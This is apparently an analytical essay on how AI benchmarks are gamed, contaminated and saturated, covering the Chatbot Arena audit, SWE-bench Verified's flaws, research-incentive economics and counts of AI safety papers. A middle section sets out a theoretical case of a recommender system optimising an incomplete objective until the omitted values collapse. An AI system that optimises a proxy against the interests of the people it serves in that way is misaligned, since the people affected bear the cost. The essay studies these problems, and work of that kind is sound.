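Earlier work found that training every model on the same practice data before a test makes comparisons more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that on reasoning tasks, the result can depend heavily on which practice data the tester chooses. Suitable data may not exist. MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, tests general knowledge, but the training data supplied with it focuses on reading comprehension. For clinical decisions, doctors would have to write the practice set. The paper proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and needs no training set, but outsiders still can't apply it to a model that its developer won't let them train.

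Hardt reports that rankings combining many tasks necessarily become less stable as the tasks become more diverse, though such rankings look harder to game because a company would have to train its model for every task at once. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites further evidence that rankings are fragile. In one study, small changes such as reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions shifted rankings substantially. In another, removing a tiny fraction of human votes could change which model came first.

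### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, seemed to avoid most of these problems because it has no fixed test to leak. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

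P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site estimates the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to points. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the audit after noticing that one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. Their central finding was that a company could privately test as many variants as the site would accept and publish only the best score. From January to March 2025, they collected contests that included unreleased models and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The method is approximate,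 since a model can answer wrongly. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google over the whole period, but none from academic laboratories.

This is deliberate regressional Goodharting, and its size is disputed. To measure it, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. The margins do overlap, at about 20 points each, but a company exploits this noise when it keeps the best of many scores. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

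LMArena's better argument is that the advantage from luck shrinks over time, because people go on voting after a model's release and the new votes pull its score back towards its true level. LMArena estimates the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about six points, so the best score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues also report a much larger gain from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects, rightly it seems, that the result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

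Companies, however, enter different versions of a model, not identical copies. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. LMArena considers such selection a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the chosen version is better for customers in general, but less so if it merely suits the people who vote on the site. Because some scores were hidden, readers of the leaderboard could not tell whether a company had succeeded on its first attempt or its twenty-seventh. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public replies did not address the hidden scores.

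The audit also found that large companies received far more of the data. A company can keep the requests its models answer, so each appearance gives it examples of what the site's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

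Past requests are useful because users repeat themselves. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on the same amount of text, varying only the share that came from the Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. A language model compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU to check general knowledge.

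| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which is what causal Goodharting would look like. It could also mean that the model got better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask, since MMLU doesn't test conversation. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the experiment can't show a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena requests, for the same reason that drilled pupils' results stop matching. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like questions, but weaker evidence of how far it would raise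 a model on the leaderboard.

The last finding was that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. These removals also affect the rankings of the models that remain. The Bradley–Terry model can rank two systems that never met if a chain of shared opponents connects them, but it assumes that the contests stay similar. On the Arena they changed, with the share of requests in English falling from over 80% to nearly 50% in under two years. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

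LMArena denies favouring anyone. It says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it tested nine of Cohere's own unreleased models in early 2025. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, giving 40.9% instead. The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private (29.7%). Together these make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

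LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. If a company tests more than ten variants at once, its score will be provisional until 2,000 new votes come in, which is a sensible way to deal with luck. But Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a cap on private variants and permanent publication of every score. In its reply, LMArena kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

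The ranking's influence on researchers is less clear. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, and found that they deeply distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. When choosing a model, seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. Those who study language models, where leaderboards matter most, felt the most pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked system.

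### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks can check whether a model's code works by running it, so they don't depend on votes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. To pass, the fixed code must satisfy hidden tests that check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to routinely report their scores on this version when announcing new models.

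In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it, for reasons given in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the test's. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found that 59.4% had serious faults:

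- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the report had not requested. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
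- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI looked only at problems that were difficult for its model, so these figures don't describe the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Even if all the others were sound, a capable programmer working only from the reports could not expect to score much above 84%. The leading models were already close to that score, in the range where extremal Goodharting begins.

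Contamination let models exceed the limit. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the engineers' review suggested were almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the report did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. To test for memorization, OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Gemini produced both for one problem when given only its ID number.

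The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one name for a function, a model that remembers the original repair will pass, while one that solves the problem from scratch will probably fail. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

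OpenAI switched to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding problems, and recommended that other companies do the same. OpenAI's contamination check also found some leaks there, but they were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix.

### What one score leaves out

A score can mislead even when nobody has gamed it, if readers think it measures something it doesn't. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right in one attempt. Someone who wants to use the model thousands of times also needs to know whether it will succeed every time.

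*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, asking each model every question six times. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that require the same skill. From the results, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would correctly answer all four questions in a family four times each, for a total of 16 attempts.

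| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between the first and last of these models grows from 6.6 points to 29.4 on the stricter measure. Some widening is inevitable, since one failure in 16 is enough to fail the family. If failures were unrelated, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would have only a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of passing all 16 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Consistent failures are also easier for users to work around, because they can learn which tasks to avoid. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The one-attempt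 score does not distinguish between the two. Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals rather than wrong answers, and counting those as correct would raise its stricter score to 67.4%.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Letting the models reason longer helped little with these. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, its stricter score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. A single average over all the questions would also hide this difference.

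The percentages do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The stricter measure also has no human baseline. People answered the original questions once each and were right 90.8% of the time, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5's one-attempt score on the full set. Someone asked to answer 16 such questions in a row would presumably make mistakes too.

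### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so nearly alike that the test can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. They divided the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the amount of error to expect in that gap:

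R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

They then converted R into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. They counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7.

The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Treated as a test of 100 questions, it has an expected error of 4.4 points and an index of 0.82, which is highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the expected error is 0.44 of a point and the index is practically zero. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands, though the order from least to most saturated changed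 little. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of benchmark become saturated than about how many have.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, although this difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowds of online workers. Whether a test used multiple choice or free answers made no clear difference. Neither did keeping the test data private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to show that it doesn't help.

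A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near its maximum. If the test is valid, they may have mastered the task, and researchers can move on. Saturation is a problem when the models still differ in ways the test is too small or too crude to detect, or when their scores have converged because they learned the test rather than the task.

Replacing a worn-out benchmark makes it possible to tell models apart again, but often not for long. SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version of an earlier test, and OpenAI abandoned it 18 months after publishing it. A replacement also interrupts the record of progress, because a score of 60% on the new test can't be compared with 80% on the old one. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a test. Kelly and colleagues have published about a fifth of their questions and keep the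 rest private.

Some replacements lack the quick, inexpensive scoring that made benchmarks attractive. OpenAI points to GDPVal, a test for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. This makes it less likely that tasks will leak or that rigid tests will reject good work. But it is expensive, and a laboratory can't use human reviewers to score a new idea every hour. Speech researchers in the 1980s could do that because their tests were automatic.

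## Why would a field neglect what it cannot score?

If nobody has agreed how to score a problem, researchers may work on it for a year and then find that reviewers disagree about whether they made progress. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes Benjamin Recht, one of the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set, on the result. Recht wrote in 2024 that machine learning resembles a huge genetic algorithm, a search method that generates many variations and keeps those that score best. In his view, it "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". Hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and trying again.

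Some of this neglect is sensible. If nobody can tell a better method from a worse one, extra effort may achieve little, and people who want results should work on something else. The worry is that scores attract more people to a problem than its importance and difficulty justify.

### What people gain from a score

A record score makes a paper easy to accept. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, repeat a complaint about a three-line review for a 2019 conference, in which the reviewer's main criticism was that the paper's results did not beat the best existing models. They blame such reviews partly on software that assigns papers to reviewers who don't know the subject. Those reviewers can still compare scores. The sociologist Bernard Koch, interviewed in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), guesses that for some tasks perhaps five graduate students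 could judge a paper and its code in detail, while a benchmark score makes the contribution clear to everyone else.

Students need accepted papers to build a career. Church and Kordoni expect many of them to search Papers With Code, a website that collected papers, datasets and scores, for a project likely to get through the next round of reviews. Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, notes that a paper can succeed by showing that a method predicts Y from X, but a paper with the negative result that nothing predicts Y invites someone to change the rules slightly and prove it wrong. Quick feedback is also enjoyable. According to Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, Mark Liberman compared repeated training and testing to gambling and called it addictive.

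Shared tests also draw in newcomers. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho argues that without shared data, code and challenges, far fewer people could have contributed to machine learning, and progress on each problem would have been much slower. But Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in another paper called *Position*, argues that competition for record scores favours laboratories with more computers, data and staff, and that reviewers tend to mistake complexity for depth. A student who can't afford to compete on a leading benchmark might therefore find an unscored problem more attractive, if they can publish the result.

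Benchmarks give funders evidence that their money is achieving something. US government research projects usually last about five years, but Church and Kordoni report that speech and language research had nearly continuous funding for three decades from the mid-1980s, when DARPA's evaluations began. Campolo compares this with the historian Theodore Porter's account of the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis only when political pressure and disputes with other agencies meant that their expert judgement was no longer enough. If this comparison is right, funders ask for numbers because they distrust a field, whether or not its problems suit measurement.

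Companies can use scores in marketing. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt observes that technology executives now recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. Recht links Meta's dismantling of its AI division to poor results in such evaluations, and says the company then spent $14 billion on new talent. But Recht also thinks that buyers will ultimately judge AI products by using them, which no leaderboard can replace. This gives companies a reason to improve some things that nobody scores, such as whether an assistant is pleasant to work with, but less reason to work on properties that customers can't see, such as whether anyone understands why the assistant behaves as it does.

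Tools also accumulate around existing tests. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and evaluation conventions, and a new approach must recreate much of this to be comparable. In machine translation, their example, researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods had better-developed tools and continued to dominate until faster computers, more data and better training methods made neural systems competitive. The benchmarks may have delayed the change, but they also helped to confirm it once the neural systems were good enough. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can also favour some types of model over others.

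A search engine can also steer people towards popular tests. Church and Kordoni found that the one for the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing, suggested datasets and models, including SQuAD, a reading test, and BERT, a language model. The organisers, by contrast, divided submissions by subject, such as syntax or dialogue.

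### Dividing effort between two tasks

Economists have studied the same difficulty in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer cannot watch a worker directly but sees noisy measurements of the work. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result. What the arrangement is worth to the worker is

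α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t is the list of efforts, μ(t) is the result they would produce without noise, α is the list of bonus rates, and β is the fixed wage. C(t) is the worker's personal cost of effort. The last term is the cost of risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and with the noise in the measurements, Σ. Bonuses for a badly measured task expose the worker to luck, and the employer has to compensate for that with higher pay. A bonus is pointless if the measurement carries no information.

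A small example, leaving out noise, shows how a bonus for one task can reduce work on another. A researcher puts effort a into a benchmark and effort b into a problem nobody can score, at a personal cost of

(a² + b²)/2 + ab/2

Each unit of benchmark work earns a reward of p. Each unit of unmeasured work earns 1, which must come from something other than a score, such as curiosity or the respect of a few colleagues. The term ab/2 makes the two tasks compete, because effort on one makes extra effort on the other more costly. The researcher adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

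a + b/2 = p

b + a/2 = 1

Solving these gives a = (4p − 2)/3 and b = (4 − 2p)/3, for p between ½ and 2. The last column of the table shows the total value of the work to everyone else, assuming each unit of either kind is worth 1, minus the researcher's cost.

| Reward for measured work | Measured work (a) | Unmeasured work (b) | Total work | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
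| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 3/2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Raising the reward for benchmark work from 1 to 2 triples that work and eliminates unmeasured work, even though the reward for unmeasured work has not changed. The researcher also works harder overall, so the change may look like a success. But the burden of the extra effort outweighs what it produces, and the net benefit disappears.

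Now suppose unmeasured work is worth 1.5 a unit to everyone else, while the researcher still receives only 1 for it. The best reward for benchmark work falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the benchmark is just as accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the case for rewarding activities that compete with it for a worker's attention, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. They suggest this may explain why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary.

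The model describes an individual researcher fairly well. Time spent tuning a benchmark entry can't be spent on other work, and a more prestigious leaderboard raises the reward only for benchmark work. The model describes a whole field less well, partly because no employer sets the rewards. Church and Kordoni argue that a few influential people in government, universities and companies used to set the agenda for language research, but that it now emerges from what large numbers of researchers click on and download. Even if everyone agreed that record scores earned too much credit, nobody would have the authority to reduce it.

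A field can also assign measurable and less measurable work to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can design two jobs does best by putting the easily measured tasks in one, with strong bonuses, and the rest in the other, with weaker ones. Machine learning could similarly let some people compete on benchmarks while others work on problems without them. This fails if the same committee hires both groups and counts record benchmark scores, because the second group will have none.

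The most important assumption for this question is that the two tasks compete. If the term +ab/2 in the example is changed to −ab/2, effort on one task makes the other easier, and doubling the reward for benchmark work raises unmeasured work from 2 to about 2.7. Both effects occur in machine learning. Researchers who spend a week on a leaderboard have less time to study how models work, but the software and chips that people developed to compete on benchmarks also make models easier to study. We can't tell from the example which effect is larger.

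### Objectives that leave something out

The researcher in the example cares at least a little about the unmeasured problem, whereas a machine may optimize only the objective it was given. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing such objectives to writing employment contracts, since both require turning intentions into terms that can be put into practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze what happens when a system pursues an incomplete objective indefinitely in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

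Their example is a website that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than community well-being, so the designers tell the system to maximise only those two.

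Suppose the site starts with 2 units of revenue, 4 of engagement quality, 6 of diversity and 6 of well-being, for a total of 18. The system might first move to 5 of each, raising the total to 20. But it can still raise the score that its designers chose. If no quantity can fall below zero, that score is highest at about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the score has more than doubled.

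Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds beyond the example. If the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name:

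- People want more of every attribute, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources.
- The objective leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
- The system keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the best attainable score.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- Among the states that resources allow, those with at least a given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, whichever level one chooses.

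The last condition prevents people from being compensated forever for what they lose. Without it, the system could keep exchanging one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and people who valued the two equally would never be worse off. The theorem requires such exchanges to become less favourable eventually. The proof starts from the highest-scoring state among those that reach a given level of utility, however low. The system can still raise its score from there by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute, so it must end up below that level.

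A research field meets some of these conditions. Researchers compete for the same reviewers, computers and grants, and their scores leave things out. The theorem is most relevant when a benchmark influences the design of a product. If engineers can gain accuracy by making a model harder to understand, and only accuracy counts, they will keep doing so. But an unsolved research problem usually doesn't get worse while people ignore it, because researchers can climb a leaderboard without destroying existing knowledge about how models work.

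A field's resources can also grow, since a successful benchmark can bring in money, as it did in speech recognition. Researchers also change their objectives over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit from an incomplete objective if they regularly revise it in light of what the system has done so far. Fields do replace their benchmarks, but Campolo describes the usual replacement as a harder test with more room for improvement. Such a test restores competition but does not add what the old one left out.

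### What papers use and what they report

If these incentives are strong, researchers should gather around recognised tests, even when others would suit their problem better. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for this in data from Papers With Code. Their main analysis covers 133 tasks and 26,691 papers. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. If n datasets have x₁ to xₙ uses, with an average of x̄, it is

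G = ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The double sum adds up the differences between every pair of datasets. Koch and colleagues then multiply G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, four datasets with 12, 5, 2 and 1 uses have a corrected coefficient of 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

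After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The estimated rise was smaller in language processing, and the direction of the trend there depended somewhat on the statistical model, so it is uncertain whether concentration increased in that field.

The researchers also found that task communities create datasets they don't use much. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets papers used were made for that task, but 57.8% of dataset uses involved datasets from other tasks. Only 7.5% of image generation papers tested their methods on data collected for that purpose. In the AIhub interview, Koch suggests that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but use a famous one so that others will take the paper seriously. Another explanation is that a good dataset can cost millions of dollars and few institutions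 have the data. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

This is good evidence that researchers are drawn to existing tests, but it does not show that they leave unscored problems. Papers With Code covers work with datasets and scores, so a problem without either would rarely appear there. Koch also stresses that the study did not examine whether concentration had harmed research. Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare methods if everyone uses a different test.

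Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, looked more directly at what researchers leave out. They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, published between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a machine learning model:

| What the paper did | Papers out of 195 |
|---|---|
| Tested on data like the training data | 175 |
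| Tested on other kinds of data | 53 |
| Reported whether differences were statistically significant | 31 |
| Reported error bars or similar | 26 |

The most common metric was accuracy or its equivalent, which 76 papers reported. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking one breed of dog for another. None of the papers analysed fairness, even though it was already a prominent subject in machine learning.

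Hutchinson and colleagues argue that the usual approach also overlooks interpretability, because it scores a model only on whether its predictions match the right answers. Two models with the same answers then count as equally good even if people can understand only one of them. This conclusion comes from how the metrics work, not from a count of papers that mentioned interpretability. Interpretability was already a research area of its own, with 12 area chairs at ACL's 2021 conference, compared with 32 for machine learning methods, the largest area. Researchers could publish work on interpretability, but someone proposing a new model for another task had little reason to show that people could understand the model.

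The sample is small, and the papers mostly aimed to compare learning methods. For that purpose, it can be reasonable to test on data like the training data and compare average accuracy. Hutchinson and colleagues worry that companies then rely on the same evidence to decide whether a model is ready to use.

They also noticed that very few papers offered only a new dataset for an existing task, and suspect that reviewers prefer new models, tasks or metrics. This could help explain why problems without a good test continue to lack one. Building a benchmark takes a lot of work, and most of the benefit goes to people who compete on it later. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a separate track for datasets and benchmarks to give more credit for this work. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt it will be enough, since researchers already create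 many datasets that hardly anyone uses.

### When the score trains the model

Until recently, a missing score mainly affected the people who might work on a problem. It now also affects how good AI systems become at that kind of problem, because developers use automatic checks as part of training. This is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. One common version works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem many times, for example writing 16 solutions to a mathematics question.
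2. A program checks each final answer and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the average score from each result. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so right answers get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the model to make the attempts with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.

If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems of suitable difficulty as well as a way to check the answers. Sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems produce 160,000 answers to grade. A computer can grade them quickly if they are numbers or programs, but a person spending ten minutes on each would need about 13 years of full-time work. Developers can use another model to grade the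 answers, but they then train the system to match that model's judgments, including its mistaken ones.

One paper argues that AI is well suited to research on the performance of computer systems, because a researcher can run a proposed design and measure its speed. In response, the engineer Marc Brooker (2025) expects AI to be most effective where such checks exist, and he thinks the same holds for the whole software industry.

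Developers are also using AI systems to improve other models' scores. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an AI agent receives a scientific task, a published paper, its code and a working reproduction of its results. It then has 12 hours and eight powerful graphics chips to improve the task's metrics, without access to the test data. An agent like this can be put to work on any problem that already has a metric, but it can't start in the same way on a problem without one. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers which found that AI tools increased individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics they collectively studied. That is consistent with AI drawing researchers towards problems it can help with, though other explanations are possible.

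Training on checkable answers seems to improve other skills too, since models are getting better at open-ended work as well as at mathematics and programming. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Its main measure is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

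In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. This is compatible with METR's finding, because open-ended performance can rise while the gap widens if models improve faster at verifiable tasks. How much faster is hard to establish, because nobody has a common scale for comparing improvements in proofs with improvements in research plans. The tenfold figure applies to METR's measure of task length, and no comparable figure exists for the quality of a research plan.

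Even a widening gap between progress on checkable and open-ended tasks would not prove that the missing checks caused it, since open-ended tasks may simply be harder. The cause of any progress on open-ended tasks is also unclear. Skills that models learn from checkable problems, such as noticing their own mistakes, might carry over to open-ended ones. But developers also train models directly on people's judgements of open-ended answers, which could produce the same improvement.

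An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train one of two identical copies of a model further on checkable problems, then ask experts to compare the copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. If the further-trained copy did much better, that would mean this kind of training can also help with problems nobody knows how to score.

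## Do alignment problems without agreed metrics get less effort and move more slowly?

If researchers prefer problems where they can improve a score, alignment problems without agreed metrics should attract few people and progress slowly. Value clarification does seem to attract very few. But interpretability has no agreed metric either, and it is the most common subject of AI safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. It is harder to tell whether a missing metric slows progress, because progress can be slow even with a good one. Protein structure prediction had a good metric and still improved little for a decade.

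### Counting safety research

The most detailed recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models.

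| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

Other counts give different shares because they count different things. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University finding that about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12.5%, were about safety and reliability. The higher share is unsurprising because reliability is a broad category and generative AI is a narrow field. The three figures can't be compared to show growth, but the yearly figures from the conference count can, because the same model applied the same rules throughout.

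The conference count leaves out much safety research, which appears as blog posts, company reports and preprints. This omission can be large for new subjects. In eight years, the conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control, which aims to prevent sabotage by models that may be misaligned. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which also covers blog posts, lists 22 pieces of work on control for a single year.

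About 600 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to technical AI safety in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. This count leaves out many academics and company researchers who do similar work under another name. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

Money is the hardest to trace. Arb Research names funders for most lines of research but seldom gives amounts. The conference count records the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. So safety research outside the companies depends heavily on one donor. But acknowledgements don't show how much that donor gave, and they leave out what companies spend on their own staff.

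### Interpretability and value clarification

The conference count also sorts the safety papers into 17 subjects, six of which are in the table.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 |
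| AI control | 9 |

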